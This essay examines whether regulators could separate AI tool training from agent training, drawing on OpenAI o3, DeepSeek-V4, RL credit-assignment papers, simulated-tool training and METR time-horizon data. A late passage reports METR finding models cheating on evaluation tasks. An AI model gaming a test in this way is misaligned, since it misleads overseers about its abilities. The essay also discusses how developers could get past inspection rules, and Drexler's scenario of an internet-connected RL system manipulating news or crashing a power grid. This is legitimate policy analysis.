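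The Institute wrote that o3 had scored 85% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. Only the preview OpenAI showed in December 2024 came near that score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within the normal spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium.

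ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains part of the difference. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The preview handled only text, could use more computation per question, and had been trained on 75% of the first ARC-AGI dataset. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and product use. Neither ARC Prize's account nor OpenAI's April announcement says whether the preview had learned to use external tools. The Institute may therefore have been right about the model it had in mind.

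Deep research makes the Institute's position harder to defend. OpenAI says an early version of o3 powered the product, which was on sale four days before the Institute published its document. That document cites deep research's score on a difficult exam. This version of o3 had trained on browsing tasks and could work alone for half an hour, so it comes much closer to the Institute's definition of strong autonomy than a text-only puzzle solver does.

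At least four models were called o3 or were versions of it: the preview, the model in deep research, the public release and codex-1. OpenAI describes the deep research model and codex-1 as optimized for their particular jobs, which suggests that further post-training accounts for much of the difference between versions. Under the Institute's scheme, one of these models might only need registration while another would need approval before training. A regulator who had registered "o3" would therefore have to review each new version OpenAI trained.

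A defender of the Institute could reasonably argue that even the public o3 belongs in the second tier, because it typically answers within a minute and then waits for the next question. But this classification depends on how ChatGPT presents the model to users, which an inspector at the training stage would also have to predict.

### DeepSeek merges its training, then splits it

OpenAI's announcements don't reveal how many environments it used, or whether it trained chat, reasoning and agent skills together. DeepSeek has published much more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a pipeline that generates agentic training tasks in bulk, intended to bring reasoning into the model's use of outside software. DeepSeek reports that this made the model follow instructions more reliably in complex interactive environments and helped its skills generalize. The training included a *mixed* RL stage,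 in which one model practises several kinds of task in the same run. This is the kind of training we would expect from premises 2 and 3.

For its next main model, DeepSeek dropped the mixed stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a two-part process. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and programming. Each specialist trains on supervised examples, then through RL, with tasks and rewards from its own domain. DeepSeek also trains specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by varying the length penalty and the amount of text the model may use.

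When a rule or a test can check the answer, the scorer is simple. For everything else, DeepSeek writes rubrics and has the model itself grade the attempts. RL then trains the model to grade and to answer together. DeepSeek says it no longer uses the separate preference model of classic chat training, and that a small, varied set of human ratings is enough.

The second part merges the specialists. DeepSeek uses more than ten of them as teachers for a single student, through *on-policy distillation*. "On-policy" means that the student writes the rollouts. At every token, a teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The quantity to be made small is

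L(θ) = w₁ D(π_θ ‖ π₁) + w₂ D(π_θ ‖ π₂) + … + w_N D(π_θ ‖ π_N)

Here π_θ is the student, π₁ to π_N are the teachers, and each w is the weight DeepSeek gives to one teacher. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that at some point in a rollout the student has a 20% chance of searching the web and an 80% chance of answering at once, while the teacher would have a 60% chance of searching and 40% of answering. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33. If training moves the student to 50% for each, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

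The student learns mainly from the teacher that fits the task, so it follows the mathematics specialist on maths problems and the programming specialist on coding problems. Many earlier projects estimated the divergence between student and teacher using only the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it compares their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries.

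These specialists are the best evidence that training has not fully converged. DeepSeek says that mixed RL often makes a model worse at some things it could already do, and that distillation practically avoids this. At least one leading developer has therefore decided to stop training every skill in one run.

Specialists could also help an inspector. To merge them, DeepSeek keeps all the teachers' weights in central storage and sorts the training samples by teacher, so that each teacher's final layer is loaded only once per small batch. An inspector with full access could use those files to find out which specialists went into the product and which tasks each one taught, and could examine each specialist's environments and scorers separately. If a specialist had trained on long, unsupervised projects, a regulator could ask DeepSeek to leave it out by setting its w to zero in the formula.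 In a mixed stage, the same tasks would be scattered through one large run.

How much this would achieve depends on how the specialists are divided. DeepSeek divides them by subject and by reasoning effort, and an inspector can't tell from either whether a person stays in charge of the result. A programming specialist has to learn to search a repository, change files and run tests. A permitted coding assistant needs the same skills, so removing the specialist would remove the assistant along with the agent.

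Developers could also easily abandon the separation. If a regulator objected to particular specialists, a developer could go back to a mixed stage. DeepSeek used one for V3.2, which it considered comparable to GPT-5, so the model would not perform unacceptably worse. A developer could also call its agent specialist a programming specialist. For now, developers seem to train separate specialists out of convenience, and an inspector probably can't rely on that separation to tell agent training from tool training.

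### What comes out of the merge

Distillation leaves DeepSeek with a single model, V4. According to the company's report, V4 serves both its chatbot and the programming interface customers use to build their own products. DeepSeek tested the larger version, V4-Pro, on Chinese writing, one of the model's most common uses. In comparisons on practical writing, it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% of the time and lost 34.1%. DeepSeek also tested V4 on software repair and web research, allowing up to 500 steps per task.

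DeepSeek's V4 keeps most of its skill at agent tasks in "non-think" mode, which is meant for fast replies to everyday questions. In that mode V4-Pro completed 59.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model has to work through a command line, compared with 67.9% at maximum effort. On MCPAtlas, which covers a wide range of outside software, it scored 69.4% in non-think mode and 73.6% at maximum effort. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and the company acknowledges problems with Terminal-Bench's environments.

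Chat and agent sessions differ partly in how the surrounding software handles the conversation. When DeepSeek's V4 has tools available, the software keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning, even after the user sends a new message, so that the model can keep track of a plan over a long task. In ordinary conversation, the software discards the earlier reasoning at each new message because keeping it brings little benefit.

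DeepSeek's sandbox platform runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster, for both post-training and evaluation. It logs every command and result in each sandbox, and the company can use the log to replay an old session exactly. An inspector would find plenty of evidence that DeepSeek trains with outside software, but that evidence would apply to V4 as a whole, including its ability to write letters in Chinese.

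The newest model in the family continues this trend. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports improvements over the earlier Flash model in both reasoning and agentic work, with larger gains in agentic work. DeepSeek recommends a moderate level of effort for "everyday agentic use", which suggests that everyday use no longer means only chat.

| Model | What the developer sells it as | Disclosed training | Missing from the published account |
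|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (February 2025) | A research agent inside ChatGPT | A version of o3; RL on browsing and Python tasks, with a model as grader | The number of tasks and environments |
| o3 (April 2025) | A reasoning model for ChatGPT and for customers' own software | RL on chains of thought and on the use of outside software | The number of environments; whether the December preview had the same training |
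| codex-1 (May 2025) | A software engineering agent | A version of o3; RL on real coding tasks in varied environments | The number of environments; how much other post-training it shares with the public o3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | A general model for a chatbot and for customers' own software | Specialists trained by RL, then more than ten merged by distillation | The number of environments behind each specialist |

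Premise 2 holds for o3, and very probably for V4. DeepSeek doesn't describe step by step how each specialist uses outside software, but V4's sandboxes and tool calls would make little sense without such training. Premise 3 holds for codex-1 and deep research if a tools-only rule would prohibit them. If the rule permitted them, they would support premise 2 instead, and premise 3 would need more autonomous systems to support it. One of the leaders of the deep research project expects that there could be such systems, and said on *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that RL on top of existing models would probably be critical to building the most powerful agents.

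There is less evidence for other developers. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was "converging" the reasoning of the o-series with the conversation and tool use of its GPT models, but we can only infer that it trains the ordinary chat behaviour of its later models this way. Applying OpenAI's disclosures to Anthropic or Google requires the further assumption that similar products are trained similarly. The Kwai Keye report describes a multi-step training stage for coding, tool use and search, which suggests that DeepSeek is not unusual among developers who publish their methods.

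### Why developers merged them

These products came to share one training process partly because one model is cheaper to run than several. Before it replies, a chatbot has to decide whether a question needs a web search and what to search for. According to DeepSeek, developers usually give this job to a separate small model, which has to read the conversation from the beginning because it can't reuse the main model's work. DeepSeek instead trained V4 to make these decisions itself when the software adds a special token to the conversation. Users wait less for the first word of the reply, and the company has one fewer model to maintain. A developer that saves money by absorbing such a small model probably wouldn't want to maintain a second large one just to keep tools and agents apart.

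Skills also carry over from one kind of task to another. *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a newsletter from Inference by Sequoia, paraphrases Fulford's account of the project she helped to lead. Her team had seen training on maths, science and coding improve models in other domains, and wondered what would happen if they trained directly on tasks from users' daily lives. They started with web browsing. The account is secondhand and includes no measurements, and DeepSeek's trouble with mixed RL shows that skills can also interfere with each other. But even imperfect transfer can make shared training attractive. DeepSeek thinks V4's good results with unfamiliar outside software show that it can work beyond the company's own framework.

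Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argues that companies make their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that developers can't just choose to build a docile tool, since training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. The site advocates a position, but its commercial argument matches what OpenAI says about its own plans. In its Codex announcement, OpenAI predicted that engineers would come to produce high-quality code mainly by handing whole tasks to several agents.

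Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, predicted much of this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first published in 2016 and has since revised. He was answering proposals like Karnofsky's, and he thought tools would lose to agents on two counts.

The first is economic. People mostly want a result, and advice is a step toward it. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would rather reach the destination without driving. Human review also holds a system back more as the software improves. If a person takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Branwen's other example is chess, where people and programs played together in teams for a time. As the programs improved, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more of the games.

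His second argument is that agents will also be better at the work meant for tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to only give an answer. Where actions help, it can do better by deciding which data to look at, how long to think, when to use a calculator or a database, and what to find out next. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned as a tool would, by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it had played against itself and seen positions that the human games did not contain.

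OpenAI's results give this argument some support. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% with a browser and Python, while o1 scored 9.1%. The tools may not explain the whole gap, because deep research also ran on a newer model. But OpenAI also found that deep research solved more of its internal expert tasks when it could make more tool calls. In both cases the product is an answer to a question, and the actions taken along the way improved that answer.

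Branwen's proof that agents are at least as good as tools assumes, as he says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and to stop. He also concedes that RL is a slow way to learn anything complex from scratch. A critic can add that modern models still get most of their ability from predicting static text and comparatively little from RL. DeepSeek's pipeline is consistent with this, since its RL begins only after pretraining and a round of supervised examples. Branwen also notes Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

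Drexler's view has not fared well in the market for general assistants, while Branwen's prediction came true in a slightly different form. He expected users to choose agents over tools, but many still choose products that look like tools, such as when they ask o3 a question or have Codex draft a change for them to review. Developers improved these products by training them as agents. Branwen allowed that regulation might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thought the pressure to build them would remain. If he is right that agents have an advantage in intelligence as well as economics, a rule against agent training would also make the permitted tools worse.

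## Does the use of reinforcement learning or of tools separate them?

An inspector could most easily answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer used RL or whether the model called outside software during training. A regulator who finds both tests too crude could ask what kind of software the model called, so that a calculator would pass but a command line would not.

### Any reinforcement learning at all

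A training run uses reinforcement learning (RL) if, at any stage, the developer scores the model's own attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Treating RL as a sign of agent training would have raised false alarms even in 2023, because the classic method of training a chat model on people's preferences is RL. In the earlier example of 200 training runs, 190 of which would produce permitted tools, an inspector using this test would have to stop every run that produced a modern assistant. The inspector would also miss an agent built from a model trained only by imitation.

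Eric Drexler gave a more basic reason to reject this test in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that RL is a way of producing software, and that the software need not be an agent. For example, researchers had already used RL to direct attention in image-recognition networks, to control a network's access to its memory, and to design other networks. The training system runs copies of the software in various environments, records the results and calculates an improved version. It does not seek reward itself, and running the copies only uses up resources.

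Drexler also thought it was a mistake to treat reward as something the product values. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, the games' scores were not comparable, so researchers had to keep adjusting them to get a useful training signal from every game. He concluded that reward is information for the training system. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the word "agent". RL researchers conventionally use it for whatever they train, which assumes an answer to the question of which training methods produce agents, so the essay recommends the neutral word "policy". An inspector therefore learns very little from finding the word "agent" in a training recipe.

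Drexler expected developers to use RL to build focused components, and found it implausible that applying RL to a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. DeepSeek's specialists match this expectation only until the company merges them into one general model. In a later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fit reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. His distinction between RL and the systems it produces doesn't depend on his forecast about focused components.

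The distinction leaves open how often RL produces agents in practice. One reply to Drexler is that RL scored on outcomes rewards persistence. Suppose a model's first repair of a bug fails its tests. The model scores 0 if it gives up, but sometimes scores 1 if it reads the error message and tries again. When it scores 1, training makes every choice in that attempt more likely, including the choice to continue. After thousands of bugs, the model may have learned to keep going until it succeeds, even though persistence was never an explicit part of the reward.

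Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes a related philosophical argument that systems trained by RL are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. Both learn to give different outputs for different inputs. But RL is also sensitive to an output's instrumental value, so it produces systems that use their outputs to influence what they encounter next and do better over a whole episode.

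The test still fails despite Butlin's argument. In single-reply chat training, the episode ends with the reply, so the model gets no practice in exploiting what happens afterwards. Butlin's sense of "agent" is also much broader than the one in a tools-only rule, since a maths solver that uses an error message to correct its code could count as an agent. His argument supports looking for multi-step RL more than for RL in general, but developers also use multi-step RL to train permitted assistants.

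### Any tool call during training

A run counts as using tools if the model calls outside software and reads the result in any rollout or example used for training. Software that only the scorer runs doesn't count, because the test would then include simple programming exercises in which the model writes one answer and a program checks it.

This test would catch the training in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), for example. The paper trained four small models, with about 1 to 7 billion weights each, to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. Each attempt could last at most six turns, and the sandbox stopped any code after three seconds. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The paper calls this "agentic training", but most people would describe the result as a better tool for doing maths.

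The researchers were trying to fix a problem with *credit assignment*, the decision about how much to reward each earlier step for the final result. The standard method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalises even a good tool call if the model goes wrong later. They found that this can discourage the model from using the tool.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three succeed in two turns each, with 40 tokens of tool calls per turn. The fourth fails after six turns, with 100 tokens of tool calls per turn. This version of GRPO averages the reward over turns, and six of the twelve turns belong to successful attempts. The mean and standard deviation are therefore both 0.5, which gives tokens in the successful attempts an advantage of +1 and those in the failed attempt −1. The successful attempts contain 240 tool-call tokens and the failed one contains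 600, for a total of 240 − 600 = −360. On balance, the update discourages tool calls even though three of the four attempts succeeded.

The proposed remedy, *transition-aware credit assignment*, has three parts. It raises the advantage of every tool-call token by the same amount, just enough to keep their average from being negative (here 360/840, or about 0.43). It also compares the rewards of attempts that used the tool with the rewards of those that answered directly, and adjusts the model's choice toward whichever did better. Finally, it trains the model to imitate stored tool calls from earlier successful attempts.

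The researchers tested the models on six sets of maths problems and compared the average scores:

| Training and use of Python | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, no Python | 21.0% | 31.6% |
| No further training, prompted to use Python | 5.5% | 20.2% |
| RL without Python | 28.3% | 36.4% |
| RL with Python, standard credit assignment | 28.6% | 39.9% |
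| RL with Python, transition-aware credit assignment | 33.2% | 43.5% |

The new method beat RL without tools by 4.9 and 7.1 percentage points. With standard credit assignment, the smaller model gained almost nothing from the tool. Prompting the models to use Python without training them sharply lowered both models' average scores. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller model's score fell from 59.4% to 16.3%. The models are small, and every training run used the same random seed, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger developers' models.

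The results also complicate the claim that RL rewards persistence. Outcome-scored RL does so when persistence leads to correct answers, but it can also teach a model to stop using a tool. The models tended to call the tool again after a failed execution, but these retries were more common in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Training could therefore discourage retries, including ones that had worked. Under ReTool, another RL method in the comparison, the 1.5-billion-weight model used Python in only 1.5% of its attempts over the first 100 training steps, compared with 76% under the new method. Its accuracy on the training problems was about the same under both methods.

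An inspector can't easily avoid the false alarm by exempting this method, because the same method can produce both a maths solver and a shopping agent. The researchers separately used it to train the smaller model on WebShop, a simulated store where the model searches, navigates and buys products. Its success rate was 67.2%, compared with 56.8% under standard credit assignment. On programming problems, the average test score rose from 42.0 to 53.7. Neither comparison includes training without tools, so these figures measure the value of better credit assignment, not the value of the tool.

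Search raises the same problem. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model reasons, writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and then searches again or answers. The reward depends only on whether the answer matches the correct one. The instructions don't restrict the number of searches, though there is a fixed limit on actions. The model chooses its own actions over several steps, but the user gets only a short answer.

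A developer could also avoid this test by training a model only on text and connecting it to software afterwards. The results with prompted models suggest that small models trained this way would often make poor agents, though a more capable model might need less practice.

### Reading, writing and the live internet

A regulator could narrow the test by permitting training with harmless software and prohibiting training with software that can act on the world. One way to draw this line is to separate tool calls that *read*, which leave everything outside the model unchanged, from those that *write*, which change something outside it.

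This would wrongly flag coding assistants, which have to edit files. Luo and colleagues' bug fixer edited files throughout its training. It would also miss agents that do long investigations only by reading, as OpenAI's deep research mostly does.

The rule is also difficult to apply to simulations. Luo and colleagues' errand model placed orders in simulated shops, so it changed only a practice database. If the rule counts only changes to the real world, a developer can train a purchasing agent without triggering it. Counting simulated changes as well would require the inspector to decide what each database entry represents, and an edit to a practice customer record might train either a clerk's assistant or an autonomous manager.

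Write access still matters a lot for safety. Drexler himself warned about an RL-driven system with read and write access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall. But this danger comes from the access the system has when it runs, and a developer can train it in a simulation and connect it to real accounts later.

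Whether training uses the live internet or an offline copy is easier to observe, because an outside connection produces traffic that an inspector can monitor. A test based on this difference would still raise a false alarm for a permitted research assistant that practises on live websites. A developer may also be able to avoid the traffic by replacing the websites with stored pages. In Jin and colleagues' mathematical description of training, the search engine is a function, R, that takes a query and returns passages, and the formula is the same whether R searches the live web or a collection on a local disk.

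Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, went further. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to use more than 5,000 tools, none of which had to exist as working programs. They started with dialogues that another language model had written, including made-up tool calls and results. If the model in training made exactly the same call as in the dialogue, it received the recorded result. Otherwise, another model read examples from the dialogue and invented a plausible result. That same model also judged whether the attempts met a checklist for each turn.

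They used about 8,000 dialogues for initial supervised training and another 8,000 for RL, which took 680 hours on 64 GPUs. They then compared RL with further supervised training on the second set of dialogues. The scores below are percentages or points out of 100.

| Test | Further supervised training | RL with simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4 (tool use over several user messages) | 26.8 | 36.5 |
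| BFCL-V4 (web search) | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use in conversation) | 55.3 | 68.2 |

The web-search score doubled even though the model had not used a real search engine during RL. But on τ²-Bench, the model remained behind two open models that scored about 32. Zhang, Song and colleagues attribute this partly to training on at most 30 turns, when the test can require 200. A simulator may be less useful for repairing a large program, because it would have to predict correctly what thousands of lines of code will do.

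An inspector who monitored the network or looked for sandboxes running external software would miss this kind of training, because from outside it looks like language models sending text to one another. Someone with the logs could recognise the tool calls by their format, but a developer might disguise them by having the simulator describe each result in ordinary sentences. A rule broad enough to cover that would also apply to a chat model practising conversation with a simulated customer.

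### Is a code interpreter a calculator?

A code interpreter is the hardest software to classify. A calculator only returns the value of an expression, while a command line can run any program installed on the computer. A Python interpreter can do either. One line can multiply two numbers, and the next can delete a file, start another program or, if the sandbox allows it, send a message over the internet. An inspector who sees "Python" in a training recipe therefore has to check the sandbox's settings.

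If the regulator classifies the interpreter as a command line, the test will wrongly flag every maths solver that trains with it, but if the regulator classifies it as a calculator, a developer can train a coding agent through Python and pass. As a compromise, the regulator could permit an interpreter only in a sandbox that blocks the network, forbids access to files and other programs, allows only approved mathematical libraries, and erases its memory after every call. The interpreter's effects would then be close to those of a calculator.

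The model would still learn more from it than arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues argue that the interpreter is "not merely a calculator, but a cognitive tool". They had another model classify how their trained 30-billion-weight model used code in the problems it solved. The trained model used code to explore more often than just to do precise arithmetic. For example, it worked out small cases to guess a pattern or searched through possible arrangements.

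On one counting problem, the model used Python more like a calculator before tool training than after it. Before training, it worked out the solution in words and arrived at 75.625, which can't be right for a count. It then called Python once, near the end, and copied its mistaken assumptions into the code. The program rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. After training, the model ran code at intermediate steps, used each result in the next step, and got the correct answer, 88.

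The trained model tries something, reads the result and chooses the next step, and fixing bugs at a command line requires the same habit. Cheng and colleagues trained only on mathematical data, yet the 30-billion-weight model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of code generation, rose from 61.5% to 73.2%. Some of this gain may come from having an interpreter during the test, but the result is still a reason to doubt that restricting the training sandbox would confine the skill to mathematics.

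Some restrictions would also make the permitted product worse. Cheng and colleagues' sandbox remembers variables between calls, so a model can build on earlier results in small steps. A small model that learned this style from its teacher made about 29 calls and wrote about 37,000 tokens per problem. Another, whose teacher wrote longer, self-contained programs, made about one call and wrote 68,000 tokens. Erasing the memory after every call would probably push models toward the second style. A regulator could let the memory persist, but the model could then use the interpreter to store and continue its work.

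### What a ban on tool calls in training would cost

A regulator could give up on classifying software and prohibit all tool calls during training, while still letting people connect finished models to software. To estimate the cost, we need to separate the effect of training with tools from the effect of having them during a test. Cheng and colleagues provide both comparisons on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems:

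| Model | Stage | Tested without Python | Tested with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Before tool training | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| 4 billion weights | After tool training | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| 30 billion weights | Before tool training | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| 30 billion weights | After tool training | 71.0% | 82.5% |

Access to Python lowered the models' scores by 4 and 8 points before tool training and raised them by 12.8 and 11.5 points afterwards. If a ban had prohibited tool training but allowed tools in the finished product, users of these models would have got better results with Python switched off.

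For the larger model, the ban could have reduced the best available score from 82.5% to 66.0%. This probably overstates the loss, because the training also included ordinary text solutions and problems the model solved without Python, which a developer could keep. If those parts accounted for all the improvement without Python, the model would still reach 71.0%, a loss of 11.5 points. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* offers a more direct comparison with tool-free RL, using smaller models. A ban would have lowered their scores by 0.3 and 3.5 points with standard credit assignment, or by 4.9 and 7.1 points with the improved method. The loss from a ban may therefore grow as developers get better at training with tools.

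Jin and colleagues compared their trained models on factual questions with methods that could retrieve documents during the test but had not been trained with RL to search. Average performance across seven sets of questions was 41% higher for the larger model and 20% higher for the smaller one. These are relative improvements, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. Under a ban, a research assistant could still search, but probably less well.

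All these results come from open models with at most 30 billion weights, and the largest commercial models could lose more or less than these did. Developers might recover some of the loss with larger models. On BeyondAIME, Cheng and colleagues report 71.8% for a text-only Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without tools. Both scores are below the 82.5% that the 30-billion-weight model reached with Python. A ban on tool calls would encourage developers to use more computation to make up for the missing tools, which would conflict with a cap on computation such as the Future of Life Institute's.

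## Does the length of the task separate them?

A single attempt at a task can be long by one measure and short by another, which complicates using length to separate tools from agents. Many people would call a system a tool if it answers a question in a minute, and an agent if it works alone all day. A regulator might hope to turn this into a rule, since length is a number and developers already limit it in their training code.

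### Four measures of length

Suppose a model fixes a bug with 12 tool calls and 9,000 tokens, and a skilled programmer would need an hour for the same job. If the developer scores only the final result, training on that score changes the probability of everything the model wrote in the 12 turns.

| Measure | What it counts | Where an inspector would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per rollout | Requests to outside software in one attempt | The limit is in the settings, the real numbers in the logs |
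| Tokens per rollout | Text in one attempt, including what the software returned | The limit is in the settings, the real numbers in the logs |
| Human time | How long a skilled person would need for the same task | In neither; somebody has to time people or estimate |
| Credit span | How many later steps can affect the training of an action | The training code |

Tool calls and tokens are easy to count, but the counts depend on the model as well as the task. One of Cheng and colleagues' small maths models called Python often, while another hardly called it but wrote nearly twice as many tokens. A cap on calls would affect the first model and a cap on tokens would affect the second, though both were doing competition maths. Token counts also vary among larger models. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, three models used 140 million,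 77 million and 62 million tokens on the same set of tests. The model that used 77 million was GPT-5 Codex, which OpenAI sells for agent work.

The time a task takes a person is closer to what people usually mean by its length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts only coherent tasks that can't easily be split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An inspector who counted tokens could mistake those problems for a single, much longer task.

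Timing people on tasks is slow, and the results change. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it also revised the human completion times for 26 tasks. A production coding model can be trained in thousands of environments, so an inspector would mostly have to accept estimates, perhaps the developer's own.

Product announcements often give a fifth figure, the time the system spends running, which depends on the hardware and on how fast the model writes. METR warns against confusing this with the time a person would take, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

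### The published figures overlap

The largest widely cited number of tool calls comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. In its announcement of the Kimi K2 Thinking model, the company claims "up to 200 – 300 sequential tool calls without human interference". This is the company's own figure, and it is a maximum. In its tests the model could take up to 120 steps on difficult exam questions and 300 on web research, while one PhD-level maths problem took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls. NVIDIA's developer page for the model, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, says that earlier models got worse after 30 to 50 steps.

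| System | How people would describe it | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' maths solver | A tool | Limit of 128 tool calls |
| Luo and colleagues' bug fixer | A tool or an agent, depending on supervision | Limit of 100 turns; about 33,000 tokens by the end of training |
| Luo and colleagues' errand model | An agent | Limit of 40 turns; a little over 5,000 tokens |
| OpenAI's deep research | An agent that produces a report | 5 to 30 minutes of running time |
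| OpenAI's Codex at launch | An agent | 1 to 30 minutes of running time |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A general model, also used for chat | Up to 500 steps in tests |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | A "thinking agent", also used for chat | Up to 200–300 tool calls |

These figures mix limits, averages and maximums, so they can't establish the typical task length for each kind of product. But they show that the ranges overlap. The errand model's limit is less than a third of the maths solver's, and Deep research and Codex have almost the same range of running times.

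The time that tasks take people doesn't separate the products either. METR estimated that GPT-5, a general model that also runs in ChatGPT, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, the estimate was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes that easily includes GPT-5's estimate.

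Task length can also change after training. Kimi gives K2 Thinking fewer tools and turns in chat mode than in tests, to keep chat fast. An inspector who watched the training would see one model that could later work through long tasks or give quick replies.

### A cap on tool calls

The following example uses invented numbers. Inspectors again review 200 training runs, 10 of which would produce prohibited agents, and check the longest rollout each run allows.

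| Longest rollout allowed | Permitted tools | Prohibited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls or fewer | 95 | 1 |
| 51 to 100 calls | 57 | 2 |
| 101 to 200 calls | 28 | 3 |
| More than 200 calls | 10 | 4 |

If the inspectors stop every run that allows more than 100 calls, they catch 7 agents, miss 3 and raise 38 false alarms. Raising the cap to 200 calls cuts the false alarms to 10, but the inspectors miss 6 agents. Most stop orders go to permitted tools at either cap (38 of 45 at 100 calls and 10 of 14 at 200).

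The example also assumes that developers don't react. If the four agent developers above 200 calls shortened their rollouts to exactly 200, the higher cap would stop ten tools and no agents. The developers might lose little, because a model can put several commands into one script and run it with a single call.

### Why a fixed cap ages

METR's measurements suggest that any fixed cap would soon be out of date. METR gives each model a set of tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

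p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

A model's success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points imply a slope b of about 0.58, so the model would complete an eight-hour task about 43% of the time. A regulator who wanted to cap a model's abilities in human time would therefore also have to specify a success rate.

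The horizon has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A one-hour cap would have looked generous in 2023, but a general model sold for everyday chat had passed it by the summer of 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from about 7. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a figure of 3.6 months from The Information's report on METR's November update. At that rate, models would pass a cap set at ten times the current horizon in about a year.

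A cap on tool calls, tokens or running time can instead miss more agent training as models improve, because better models may need less of each for the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. Models can also do more in a single reply. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models like GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and the length of question that models can answer at that rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Developers could therefore train increasingly capable agents under an unchanged cap.

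The rates are uncertain, particularly for the newest models. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating by the models adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

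Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models still did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

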